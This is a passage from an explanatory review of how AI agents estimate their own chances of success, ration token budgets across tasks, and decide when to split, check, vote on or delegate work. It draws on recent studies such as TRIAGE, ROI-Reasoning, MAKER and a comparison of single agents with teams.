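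Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence close to the result of each run, in text-based games and a simulated online shop. On recorded runs, AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Much of this gain could have come from noticing how long a run had lasted, since a formula based only on the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86. With both factors removed, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance. When the agent acted live in one of the games, the gains in the first few steps were smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10.

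Hathidara also separated two skills that an overall AUROC combines. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Only the first skill matters for choosing whether to attempt or delegate a task.

### Whether a prompted number understates what the model could use

A model that estimates its success poorly may still have the information for a better estimate if asked differently. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate their confidence in an answer, the effort the task had required and their ability to do it. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 points,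 though this somewhat overstates the gain because the researchers chose the best rating from the same results. Most of the ratings came after the model had answered, but *Beyond Confidence* reports that effort and ability were also more reliable signals before a task.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict both the accuracy and the stated confidence of a small Qwen model from its activations, but the two predictions relied on unrelated patterns. The stated confidence seems to have reflected something other than the model's best evidence about whether it was right.

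*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could decline to answer multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer tokens each helped to predict when a model would decline, and the activations just before the answer contained more information than either. One model declined less often when the researchers artificially strengthened its internal confidence signal and more often when they weakened it, so the signal influences the choice.

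The objection is right that a prompted number loses information, but that information does little to improve the decisions an agent makes without further training. In the contract experiment, the models' choices closely followed their stated estimates. The Delegate Game requires no number, and most models still did worse than a fixed rule. Better information inside the model is useful only if something connects it to the decision, such as training on outcomes or a classifier that the operator runs on the activations.

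A record of past results can correct the overconfidence, but it doesn't help the model rank its successes above its failures. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but AUROC, which measures that ranking, stayed at 0.58. Because the estimates barely separate successes from failures, most of the corrected ones would have to lie fairly close to the average success rate of 35%. An agent that used similar estimates before starting, and could call on the stronger model for 25, would delegate almost every repair, including many it could have done itself for 5.

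## Choosing what to attempt and when to stop under a budget

Poor estimates do more harm when tasks share limited resources, because each attempt leaves less for the others. Suppose a company gives its agent four repairs to attempt and a total of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A correct repair is worth 100. The agent works on disposable copies, so a failed attempt wastes tokens but does no damage.

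| Repair | Chance of success | Tokens needed (millions) | Expected value per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 8 | 11.25 |
| B | 0.70 | 3 | 23.3 |
| C | 0.60 | 3 | 20 |
| D | 0.65 | 4 | 16.25 |

An agent that ranks the repairs by their chance of success starts with A. That leaves 2 million tokens, too few for any other repair, so the plan is worth 90. If the agent skips A, it can attempt the other three, for a plan worth 195. A would be well worth attempting if it were the only task. Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment had no such conflict, because a model could accept all nine contracts.

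This is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must choose what to pack in a bag of limited capacity. The agent should choose the set of tasks that maximizes

sum of *v*ᵢ*p*ᵢ over the chosen tasks, subject to (sum of *c*ᵢ over the chosen tasks) ≤ *B*,

where *v*ᵢ is the value of completing task *i*, *p*ᵢ the chance of success, *c*ᵢ the cost in tokens and *B* the budget.

The earlier rule of attempting whatever has a positive value still works in this example if the agent subtracts a price for tokens, set at roughly what they could earn elsewhere. At 15 per million tokens, A is worth 90 − 120 = −30, while B, C and D are worth 25, 15 and 5. But there isn't always a price that gives the right set. With only 7 million tokens, the best plan is B and D, worth 135 before the token charge. Any price low enough to make D worth attempting also makes C worth attempting, because C has the better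 return per token. Tuisov's warning about ranking by value divided by cost applies here too.

The agent also decides how long to work on each task. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that at any token budget, a response can be correct, incorrect or incomplete. A competence estimate is then a curve that gives the chance of success at each budget. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) allocate a fixed budget 16 tokens at a time according to the expected gain in accuracy. When the budget is tight, most of it goes to easy problems, where a few tokens help a lot. Hard problems get a substantial share only when the budget is large.

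The agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. At a price of 15 per million tokens, it should drop a repair if another million tokens would add less than a 15% chance of completing it, however much it has already spent. Whether to escalate the repair instead also depends on the helper's fee. The stopping rule is myopic, so the agent can stop too early.

### TRIAGE: committing to a plan before starting

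*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested how well language models solve this kind of problem when they must judge the chances and costs themselves. It used 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 30 configurations in total. Several of the commercial models were small versions, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 1,299 problems covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, coding, and expert questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

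Each model first tried every problem once, one at a time, and the researchers recorded whether the answer was right and how many tokens it took. The model then received a pool of about 30 problems and a token budget. In the main test, the budget was half the tokens the model had used on those problems in its first attempts. Before solving anything, the model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a token allocation for each. Every problem was worth one point, so the model could not infer difficulty from the points.

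The researchers used the recorded results to calculate what each plan would have scored, without running the plans, under two rules. With advisory allocations, each problem used as many tokens as it had in the recorded results, regardless of the plan's allocation, and scoring stopped at the first problem that would exceed the remaining budget. With binding allocations, a correct solution earned its point only if the model had allocated enough tokens to cover it, and the full allocation was deducted from the budget whether or not the problem earned its point.

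The efficiency of a plan is

(plan's score − average score of random orders) / (oracle's score − average score of random orders).

The oracle is the best plan for someone who knows all the recorded results. Since every problem is worth one point, it takes the problems the model had solved, starting with those that use the least of the budget, until the budget runs out. If random orders average 6 points and the oracle scores 12, a plan that scores 6.6 has an efficiency of 0.10 and one that scores 2.4 has −0.60.

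Mean efficiency across all configurations and domains was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones. The plans missed about half of the oracle's points under the advisory rule and 88% under the binding rule. The researchers always scored the random orders under the advisory rule, so those orders had no allocations to get wrong, and the −0.60 should be interpreted with care.

Performance also varied widely across models. In a single-plan test on coding problems with advisory allocations, GLM 5.1 scored 0.93, close to the oracle, while DeepSeek V3 scored −0.69, both with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning generally made models better at solving problems, but not consistently better at choosing which ones to attempt.

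### Too few tokens for solvable problems

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta investigated why binding allocations did so much harm by redividing the tokens in 1,143 half-budget plans, keeping each plan's problems, order and total budget the same. The original plans had an efficiency of 0.21 under the advisory rule and −0.57 under the binding rule. Giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20% raised the binding figure to 0.12, recovering 89% of the difference. Splitting the tokens equally among the selected problems raised it to −0.13, recovering 57%. The models could have used an equal split themselves, since it doesn't require knowing how many tokens each problem needs. Instead, they gave 80% of the selected problems too few tokens, typically about a quarter of the recorded use.

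The researchers also built pools entirely from problems a configuration had already solved, so it could not lose points by attempting problems beyond its ability. Of the 71 valid half-budget plans that ten configurations produced, 66 had a negative binding efficiency. The median was −1.69, compared with −0.92 on ordinary pools. Part of that drop comes from the scale, because random orders do well when every problem is solvable, so a plan that scores zero falls further behind them. But the models again allocated less than the recorded cost to 79% of the problems they selected.

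### Scoring against one recorded solution

All these scores depend on a single recorded solution to each problem. On another try, the model might succeed where it had failed, or write less if told its budget. Repeated recordings were fairly stable, with three attempts at a problem agreeing on right or wrong 83% of the time and token use typically varying by 13%.

Telling a model its budget made more difference. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5 to solve problems again and stay within the allocations they had set themselves. The models did so in only 37%, 16% and 6% of cases, so most of the allocations were too small for the way these models work. Yet accuracy rose for all three, with GLM 5.1 going from 10% to 61% on competition mathematics, possibly because the original solutions had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the instruction led the model to finish sooner. A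 recorded failure is therefore weak evidence that a model could not have solved the problem.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces this weakness by running each model on each problem five times at each of several budget levels. Its oracle gives every problem one of these levels, or nothing, to maximize the expected number of correct answers. The paper compares this oracle with six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The models worked through each set as they liked, with either 20% or 80% of the tokens or tool actions they had used without a budget.

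The oracle did better in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. When the models had no tools, its average lead was 1.16 correct answers out of six. Choosing levels after seeing only five runs at each somewhat inflates the oracle's score, because some levels look best by luck. But unrepresentative recordings are unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

### Spending the budget while working

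A model that can revise its plan should be able to improve on a fixed one, because it learns how hard each problem is as it works. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question had its point value printed beside it, and each exam had a single token budget. The models could work on the questions in any order and return to them later.

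The models mostly worked from the top down. The correlation between a question's position and when the model worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean following the printed order exactly. Later questions also got fewer tokens, with a correlation of −0.17 in the shortest exams and −0.48 in the longest. Effort was almost unrelated to point value, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.11. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in five-question exams, but only 40% in twenty-question exams.

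Following the printed order does no harm if the order is good, so Fan and colleagues put the hardest questions first and made the easiest worth the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in the experiment, still largely kept to the printed order, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first. The open-weight models mostly scored about the same either way.

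Telling the open-weight models to plan the budget wisely raised their coverage of the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but did not lead them to spend more effort on the valuable questions. On those exams, all seven models scored higher when each question got an equal share of the budget, by 5 points on average. Not all of that gain came from the allocation, because the models also saw each question alone in that condition. On the five-question exams, the models did slightly better with their own allocation than with an equal split.

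Wang, Ma and colleagues examined why models with tools missed problems that the oracle would have included. With the tighter action budget, four of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, most often missed them because they had used up the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, the most common cause for GPT-5.5 and three others was stopping after partial progress on a problem they had solved before. GPT-5.5 thus tended to persist too long with the tighter budget and give up too early with the looser one, as one would expect if its stopping habits changed little with the budget.

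Wang, Ma and colleagues improved three models' programming results by requiring them to probe every problem once before spending a second action on any of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 to 4.10 problems out of six. Results in mathematics and abstract reasoning were mixed. Their explanation is that models can tell from error messages and test results which programs deserve more work, but learn little from a brief look at a mathematics problem. This explanation fits the theory of the value of computation.

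Coding agents also use many tokens on tasks they fail. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 230 software repairs that all of them solved and 100 that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the failures, with an increase of under half a million for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models have no reliable way to recognize an unsolvable task and stop. A prompt in *BAGEN* (2026) addresses this decision by asking the agent, partway through a task, to estimate a range for how many more tokens it needs, or to answer "impossible" if it does not expect to finish within the limit.

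### ROI-Reasoning: training a model to skip

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a model to ration its tokens. They describe the task as an ordered stochastic multiple-choice knapsack problem. It is ordered because the model is given all the problems at the start but must answer them in sequence and cannot go back. It is stochastic because the number of tokens a problem takes becomes clear only as the model spends them, and it is uncertain beforehand whether the answer will be right. It is multiple-choice because the model picks one level of effort for each problem, including none.

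Write *V*ᵢ(*b*) for the best expected score from problem *i* onwards with *b* tokens left. Then

*V*ᵢ(*b*) = the larger of *V*ᵢ₊₁(*b*) and the expected value of [points earned on problem *i* + *V*ᵢ₊₁(*b* − tokens used)],

where the first option is to skip the problem and the second is to attempt it at the best level of effort. Suppose the model has 512 tokens left for two problems. The current one has a 0.4 chance of success and takes 400 tokens, and the last has a 0.9 chance and takes 300. The model should skip the current problem, because attempting it would gain 0.4 of a point on average and lose 0.9.

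Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in two stages instead of computing this policy. In Meta-Cognitive Fine-Tuning, the model learned to start each problem by writing a label. The label either predicted the solution's length (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marked the problem to be skipped. The training examples were the model's own correct solutions, labelled by their actual length, and problems it had failed on every sampled try, labelled "skip". In Rationality-Aware Reinforcement Learning, the model practised on sets of three problems, with a total budget of 1,024 tokens per set. It earned a point for each correct answer whose length matched its prediction.

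The table gives average scores out of 3 on test papers that put harder problems earlier.

| Version of the model | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| After both stages | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Both stages, without cost labels | – | 1.19 | 0.68 |

With 4,096 tokens the model has little need to ration, but training still raised its score by 0.49, so much of the 0.63 gain at 1,024 tokens probably came from solving problems better rather than dividing the budget better. The effect of rationing is clearer at 512 tokens. Cutting the budget from 4,096 to 512 reduced the untrained model's score by more than three quarters, but the fully trained model's by less than a fifth. The cost labels helped only at 512 tokens, a tighter budget than the model had trained on. At 1,024 tokens, the model did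 slightly better without them.

The labels matched the actual length of the solution 87% to 92% of the time. This may overstate how well the model predicts length, because it could write a solution to match its label, and the reward encouraged it to. For keeping to a budget, matching the label this way is just as useful as predicting the length. The main restriction is that a skip is final, so the model cannot take a brief look at a problem and then reconsider.

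### Errors in feasibility, cost and planning

An agent can waste a shared budget by misjudging which tasks it can do, misjudging how much of the budget each will use, or planning badly with its estimates.

The clearest evidence is for errors about cost. In the reallocation test, the plans fell 1.57 short of the oracle's efficiency of 1, and half of that shortfall disappeared when the allocations became advisory. Coding agents make similar errors. When Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the code and then asked how many tokens a repair would take, the estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the highest token count in four runs of the same repair was about twice the lowest. Estimating can also be expensive. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the repair, but estimates by Claude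 Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the repair.

Models misjudge which problems they can solve, leaving out some that they can and attempting some that they can't. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta set the budget at the full recorded usage and made allocations advisory, a plan that listed every problem would have earned every available point. The models' plans still missed 29% of the points because they left out problems the models had solved. In Fan and colleagues' exams, about a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed even when given up to 40,960 tokens for each one separately.

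Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also mixed in questions that nobody could answer from the information given. These made up 62.5% of the pools on average, and the models assigned them 51% of the tokens in their plans, only a little better than an even split across all questions. Among the ten models tested with and without extended reasoning, using it raised the share of unanswerable questions left out of the plan from 26% to 47%.

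It is unclear how much of the other half of the shortfall in the reallocation test comes from such mistakes. That half also reflects the order of the problems, and part of it is not an error, because the oracle uses information about which attempts happened to succeed.

The exams provide the best evidence of bad planning. Point values were printed beside the questions, so the models did not have to estimate them. Misjudging their chances of success or how much of the budget each question would use therefore cannot fully explain why point values had so little effect on the models' choices. TRIAGE cannot isolate planning because the models never stated their chances of success. None of these experiments tested planning directly by giving a model the true chances and budget use and asking it only to choose. Bad planning would be the easiest of the three errors to fix, because a short program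 can find the best plan for 30 tasks once someone supplies the chance of success and budget use for each.

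## When splitting a task pays

The repair example assumed that splitting the job into three parts would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.729. But three parts give the agent three places to fail, so a split helps only if something about it makes the work more reliable, cheaper or faster.

### The half-life argument

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its 16-hour ones.

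In this model, dividing a task doesn't change its probability of success. Each hour of the eight-hour task succeeds with probability 0.917, so all eight succeed with probability 0.917⁸, or 0.5, the same as for the undivided task. If the repair worked this way, each third of it would succeed with probability 0.843 instead of the assumed 0.9. The split would then be worth 25, 10 less than attempting the whole repair, because it costs 10 more and is no more likely to succeed.

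The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. But in February 2026 Ord withdrew the claim of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Under a model with one more parameter, the failure rate of every AI system appeared to fall as a task went on. Taken literally, this counts against splitting a task, because each fresh start would return the agent to the early stage, when the failure rate is highest. With the typical value of that parameter, an agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would complete a one-hour part 82% of the time, and all eight parts only 20% of the time.

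*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. A curve of success against task length compares different tasks, so it can suggest a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay. For example, suppose that each task has its own constant failure rate, and that these rates are exponentially distributed with a mean of one failure per eight hours. The share of *t*-hour tasks the agent completes is then 8/(8 + *t*), the curve used earlier for an agent with an eight-hour horizon. Splitting an eight-hour task leaves its chance of success at 0.5, because the failure rate within each task is constant. But the agent completes 89% of one-hour tasks, and 0.89⁸ is 0.39, so treating the eight parts as unrelated one-hour tasks would make splitting look harmful. That calculation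 is wrong because parts of the same task tend to be easy or hard together.

### Fresh context

A stretch of work may also be harder inside a long task than on its own. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list and then add the next entry in the other. The 48-step chains began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step chains. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain continued to step 96.

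The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the first model's loss and about half of the second's, though they added only 144 tokens for the first model. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate fell back to the level of the short chains. This is good evidence that splitting can make the same work more reliable. But Zhao supplied the correct value from step 24. Without a way to verify that value, a fresh agent would sometimes start from a wrong number and reach a wrong answer even if it made no mistakes of its own.

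These were arithmetic exercises for two fairly small models. A coding agent's context is different because some of what the agent has read about the program will help with the next part of the task, and a fresh agent has to read it again or do without it.

### Checking and retrying parts

Splitting also creates places to check the work. Suppose that in the repair example a perfect check costs 3 per part, and that the agent can retry a failed part once for 4. If the retry also succeeds with probability 0.9, each part ends up right with probability 0.99, and all three do with probability 0.97. The agent pays 15 for the parts, 9 for the checks and 1.2 on average for retries, so

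value of the checked split = 150 × 0.9703 − 50 − 25.2 = 70.3.

Without checks the split was worth 44.35, and delegating the whole repair was worth 60, so the checks change the agent's best choice.

An agent can also check a repair it attempts whole, and the same check and retry would raise the value of that attempt from 35 to 66.4. If the agent also checked its retries, and submitted nothing when a retry failed, the whole attempt would be worth 73.2 and the split 70.9. In a job this small, nearly all of the benefit comes from checking rather than splitting.

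Checking each part saves far more work in a long task than in a short one. Suppose every part succeeds with probability 0.9 and the agent keeps trying until its work passes a perfect check. With three parts, it makes an average of 3.3 attempts at individual parts in total if it checks each one, and 4.1 if it checks only the finished whole and starts again after a failure. With 50 parts, it makes about 56 attempts if it checks each part and 9,700 if it checks only the whole.

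These figures assume that a retry is as likely to work as a first try. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail, which suggests that a retry is often less likely to work. If a retry works only half the time, the checked split is worth 53.4, and the agent should delegate instead. If the checks catch only half of the wrong parts, the split is worth about 52, even with fully effective retries. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents reviewing finished patches could barely tell good ones from bad, so a check should rely on stronger evidence than another review by the same model, such as a test that used to fail.

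Splitting a task can also help without making the agent more reliable. If the parts don't depend on each other, several agents can do them at once. When each of three parts takes an hour and each hour of delay lowers the plan's value by 5, doing them in parallel saves two hours and so raises the value by 10. The agent can also give parts to a better worker, as when the stronger model raised the value of the three-part plan to about 65.5.

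### Voting on every step

If there is no reliable check, a system can repeat a step and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that does this for every step. Each call to the language model handles only one step, and MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

The chance that the right answer wins is easy to work out in the worst case, where every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. Let *p* be the probability that one vote is right. Any sequence of votes that ends in victory for the right answer has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends in victory for the wrong one. The first sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair,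 which gives

chance that a step is right = *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ) = 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If the task has *s* steps, all of which must be right, and errors in different steps are independent, then

chance that the whole task is right = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose that *p* is 0.999 and the task has 1,048,575 steps. With one vote per step, the chance of finishing without an error is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. It rises to 0.35 with a margin of two votes and to 0.999 with a margin of three. Each extra vote in the margin makes an error at each step about a thousand times less likely. The margin therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and a margin of four would be enough for a billion steps.

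The average number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), which is barely more than three in this example but rises steeply as *p* approaches one half. At *p* = 0.6, a 90% chance of finishing the million steps would require a margin of 40 and about 200 votes per step. When *p* is below one half, voting in this worst case makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models asked to write out the whole solution had succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a margin of three votes.

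Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the steps and the strategy. Each call gave the model a description of a method that solves the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return only the next move and the resulting position. The run therefore shows that a system can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, but not that a model can find one. They leave that to future work, apart from some promising early tests in which models split large multiplications themselves. A coding agent, by contrast, starts with a description of a fault and has to work out the steps as it goes.

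Voting also requires the system to recognize when two answers agree. This is easy for Hanoi moves, which are either identical or different, but harder for repairs, because two correct repairs may look nothing alike.

Errors on the same step were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding malformed answers and those longer than 750 tokens, since a long answer usually meant the model had become confused. About one in ten answers above roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. More votes would not help with a step the model consistently misunderstands.

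### The best size for a part

Meyerson and colleagues conclude that one step per call is cheapest. Their formula assumes that a call covering ten steps costs ten times as much as a call covering one. In practice, each call or helper also has a fixed cost for writing its instructions, processing the background, and checking and collecting the result.

Suppose that each step costs 1 and succeeds with probability *p*, and that every part has a fixed cost of *h*, which includes a perfect check. The agent repeats a part until it passes. A part with *m* steps then takes an average of 1/*p*ᵐ tries, so

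average cost per step = (*m* + *h*)/(*m* *p*ᵐ).

The table applies this to a 200-step task with *p* = 0.99 and *h* = 5.

| Steps per part | Average cost of the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,212 |
| 5 | 421 |
| 20 | 306 |
| 50 | 364 |
| 200 (no split) | 1,530 |

Very small parts waste money on handovers, while a single error in a very large part means paying to repeat good work. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives *m*(*m* + *h*) = *h*/(−ln *p*), so the best part size *m* is about 20 steps here. With no fixed cost, the best part would be a single step, as Meyerson and colleagues found.

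If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the best length for each part would grow from 20 steps to about 68. A split that suits one model may therefore be too fine for its successor, and a fixed splitting template will go out of date as models improve.

### How people choose subgoals

Splitting a task can also make it easier to plan. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone planning a walk from work to an unfamiliar post office. If the person knows the way to a café in that direction, planning a route through the café takes less thought, even if it makes the walk slightly longer.

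Their theory scores each leg of a journey as

value of heading for a subgoal = −(expected steps in the route) − (expected time spent finding it).

The planner chooses the sequence of subgoals with the highest total. The best decomposition of an environment is the set of subgoals that gives the highest average total over the journeys the person may have to make. This is a form of rational metareasoning because the theory measures thinking and walking in the same units.

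Splitting a task can save a lot of search. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a search across an open grid that examined 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with one. In open space, the area a search covers grows roughly with the square of the distance, so two searches of half the length together cover about half the area of one full search. But the benefit depends on the layout of the space and the method of search. In one of the networks in the 2020 paper, no choice of subgoal improved on planning the whole route at once. In the later paper's example, a subgoal made the search longer for a planner that wanders at random, because the planner could otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

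Correa and colleagues tested the theory on people using 30 networks drawn at random from the 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations. Each of the 806 participants included in the analysis practised finding their way around one network, then said which locations they would use as subgoals. The theory predicted their choices better than two rival accounts of ideal planning, provided that it assumed a search that looks a little further ahead on each pass. A simple measure of how often a location lies on the shortest routes between others predicted the choices even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this measure instead of doing the full calculation that the theory requires.

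The evidence that people act on these subgoals is weaker. When several routes were equally short, 75.3% of the routes participants took passed through the subgoal they later named, but random choice among those routes would have given 70.5%.

This theory leaves out failure, since the walker always reaches its destination. For a language agent, both reasons to split a task can apply at once. A good intermediate target, such as a small program that reproduces the fault, leaves the agent fewer possible causes to consider and gives it something to check.

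### Splitting only when needed

An agent can attempt the whole repair first and split it only if the attempt fails, provided it works on a disposable copy and a free, reliable test reveals failure. With the original figures, this approach is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 44.35 − 5 = 72.7, far more than splitting at once. Like the figure for delegating after a failed attempt, this one is somewhat optimistic.

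*ADaPT* (2023) was an early language-agent system built on this idea. One model attempts a task, and if it judges that it has failed, another splits the task into a few steps. The system handles each step in the same way, down to a fixed depth. Compared with systems that never split or always planned in advance, it raised success rates by up to 28 percentage points in a text-based household game, 27 in a simulated online shop and 33 in a crafting game. The models of that time were much weaker than current ones. Such a system also splits at the right moments only if the agent recognizes its own failures.

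*Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) makes the choice at the start instead. A model selects one of several ways to decompose the task, and a separate step verifies the result. On the benchmarks tested, this gave a good balance between accuracy and cost. Choosing first avoids hopeless attempts but gives up the evidence about the task that an attempt would provide. The better order depends on how many resources an attempt uses and whether the agent can undo it.

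### When teams do better than one agent

The largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested a single agent and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. In a centralized team, a coordinator splits the task among helpers and combines their results. In the other three kinds, agents work separately, debate, or mix coordination with debate, so the centralized team is the closest test of decomposition.

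| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a coordinator | Range across all four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −1.2% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 0.522 | −3.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Terminal tasks | 0.344 | −19.2% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
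| Crafting in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The average change was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one helper could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third examined operations, and none of them needed the others' results. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and making the wall. A centralized team had one helper research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and everyone could already see the inventory. The team had no more compute than the single agent, so these extra steps left less for the crafting.

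The results for software repairs and terminal tasks are less certain. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so individual success rates have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A simple calculation shows why there might be such a point. Suppose a single agent succeeds on a fraction *P* of tasks, and that a team rescues a fraction *f* of its failures but spoils a fraction *g* of its successes. Then

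change in success rate = *f*(1 − *P*) − *gP*,

which is positive only if *P* is below *f*/(*f* + *g*). As the single agent improves, the team has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. If *f* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.25, the team stops helping at a success rate of 0.44. But *f* and *g* depend on the task, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold everywhere.

The table supports this. The single agent had similar success rates on financial analysis (0.349) and terminal tasks (0.344), yet the coordinator raised the first rate by 80.8% and lowered the second by 19.2%. The team must have succeeded on at least 43% of the financial analysis tasks that the single agent failed, and failed on at least 19% of the terminal tasks that the single agent completed. On office tasks, where the single agent was well above the threshold, teams that debated still gained 5.6%.

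The statistical support for the 45% threshold is also thin. Kim and colleagues derive it by dividing one regression coefficient by another. One of the two, the effect of adding agents when the single agent's success rate is average, is indistinguishable from zero. The other measures how the benefit of adding agents falls as the single agent improves, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks (six), so the researchers call it directional. They describe the falling returns as their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate remains significant. But that coefficient is positive, and mainly reflects that tasks that are easy for a single agent are also easier for teams. The threshold did correctly predict whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, all in software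 repair or terminal tasks.

Their full model, which also uses measures of team coordination and the number of tools, predicts more than the threshold does. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a model based on capability alone. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the model, and it predicted success rates much less accurately on a benchmark it had not seen.

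### Competence estimates as a guide to splitting

The 45% threshold applies to average success on a benchmark, but an agent has to decide about one task. With an estimate of *p* for that task, the agent can recognize when splitting is pointless. In the repair example, even a three-part split that always worked would be worth only 85 after its cost of 15, so an agent whose *p* is above 0.933 should attempt the repair whole. If *p* is lower, a split could do better, but the agent can't determine from *p* alone whether it would. The financial and terminal tasks, for example, had nearly the same single-agent success rate but needed opposite decisions.

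The agent therefore also needs to know the task's structure, such as whether one part needs another's result and whether it can check the parts separately. It can see some of this in advance, since a database migration clearly divides into parts, while a timing bug that involves several modules may not.

An overconfident agent splits tasks too rarely, because when its estimate of *p* is wrongly close to 1, splitting seems to gain nothing. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 0.99, so it would almost never have a reason to split a repair.

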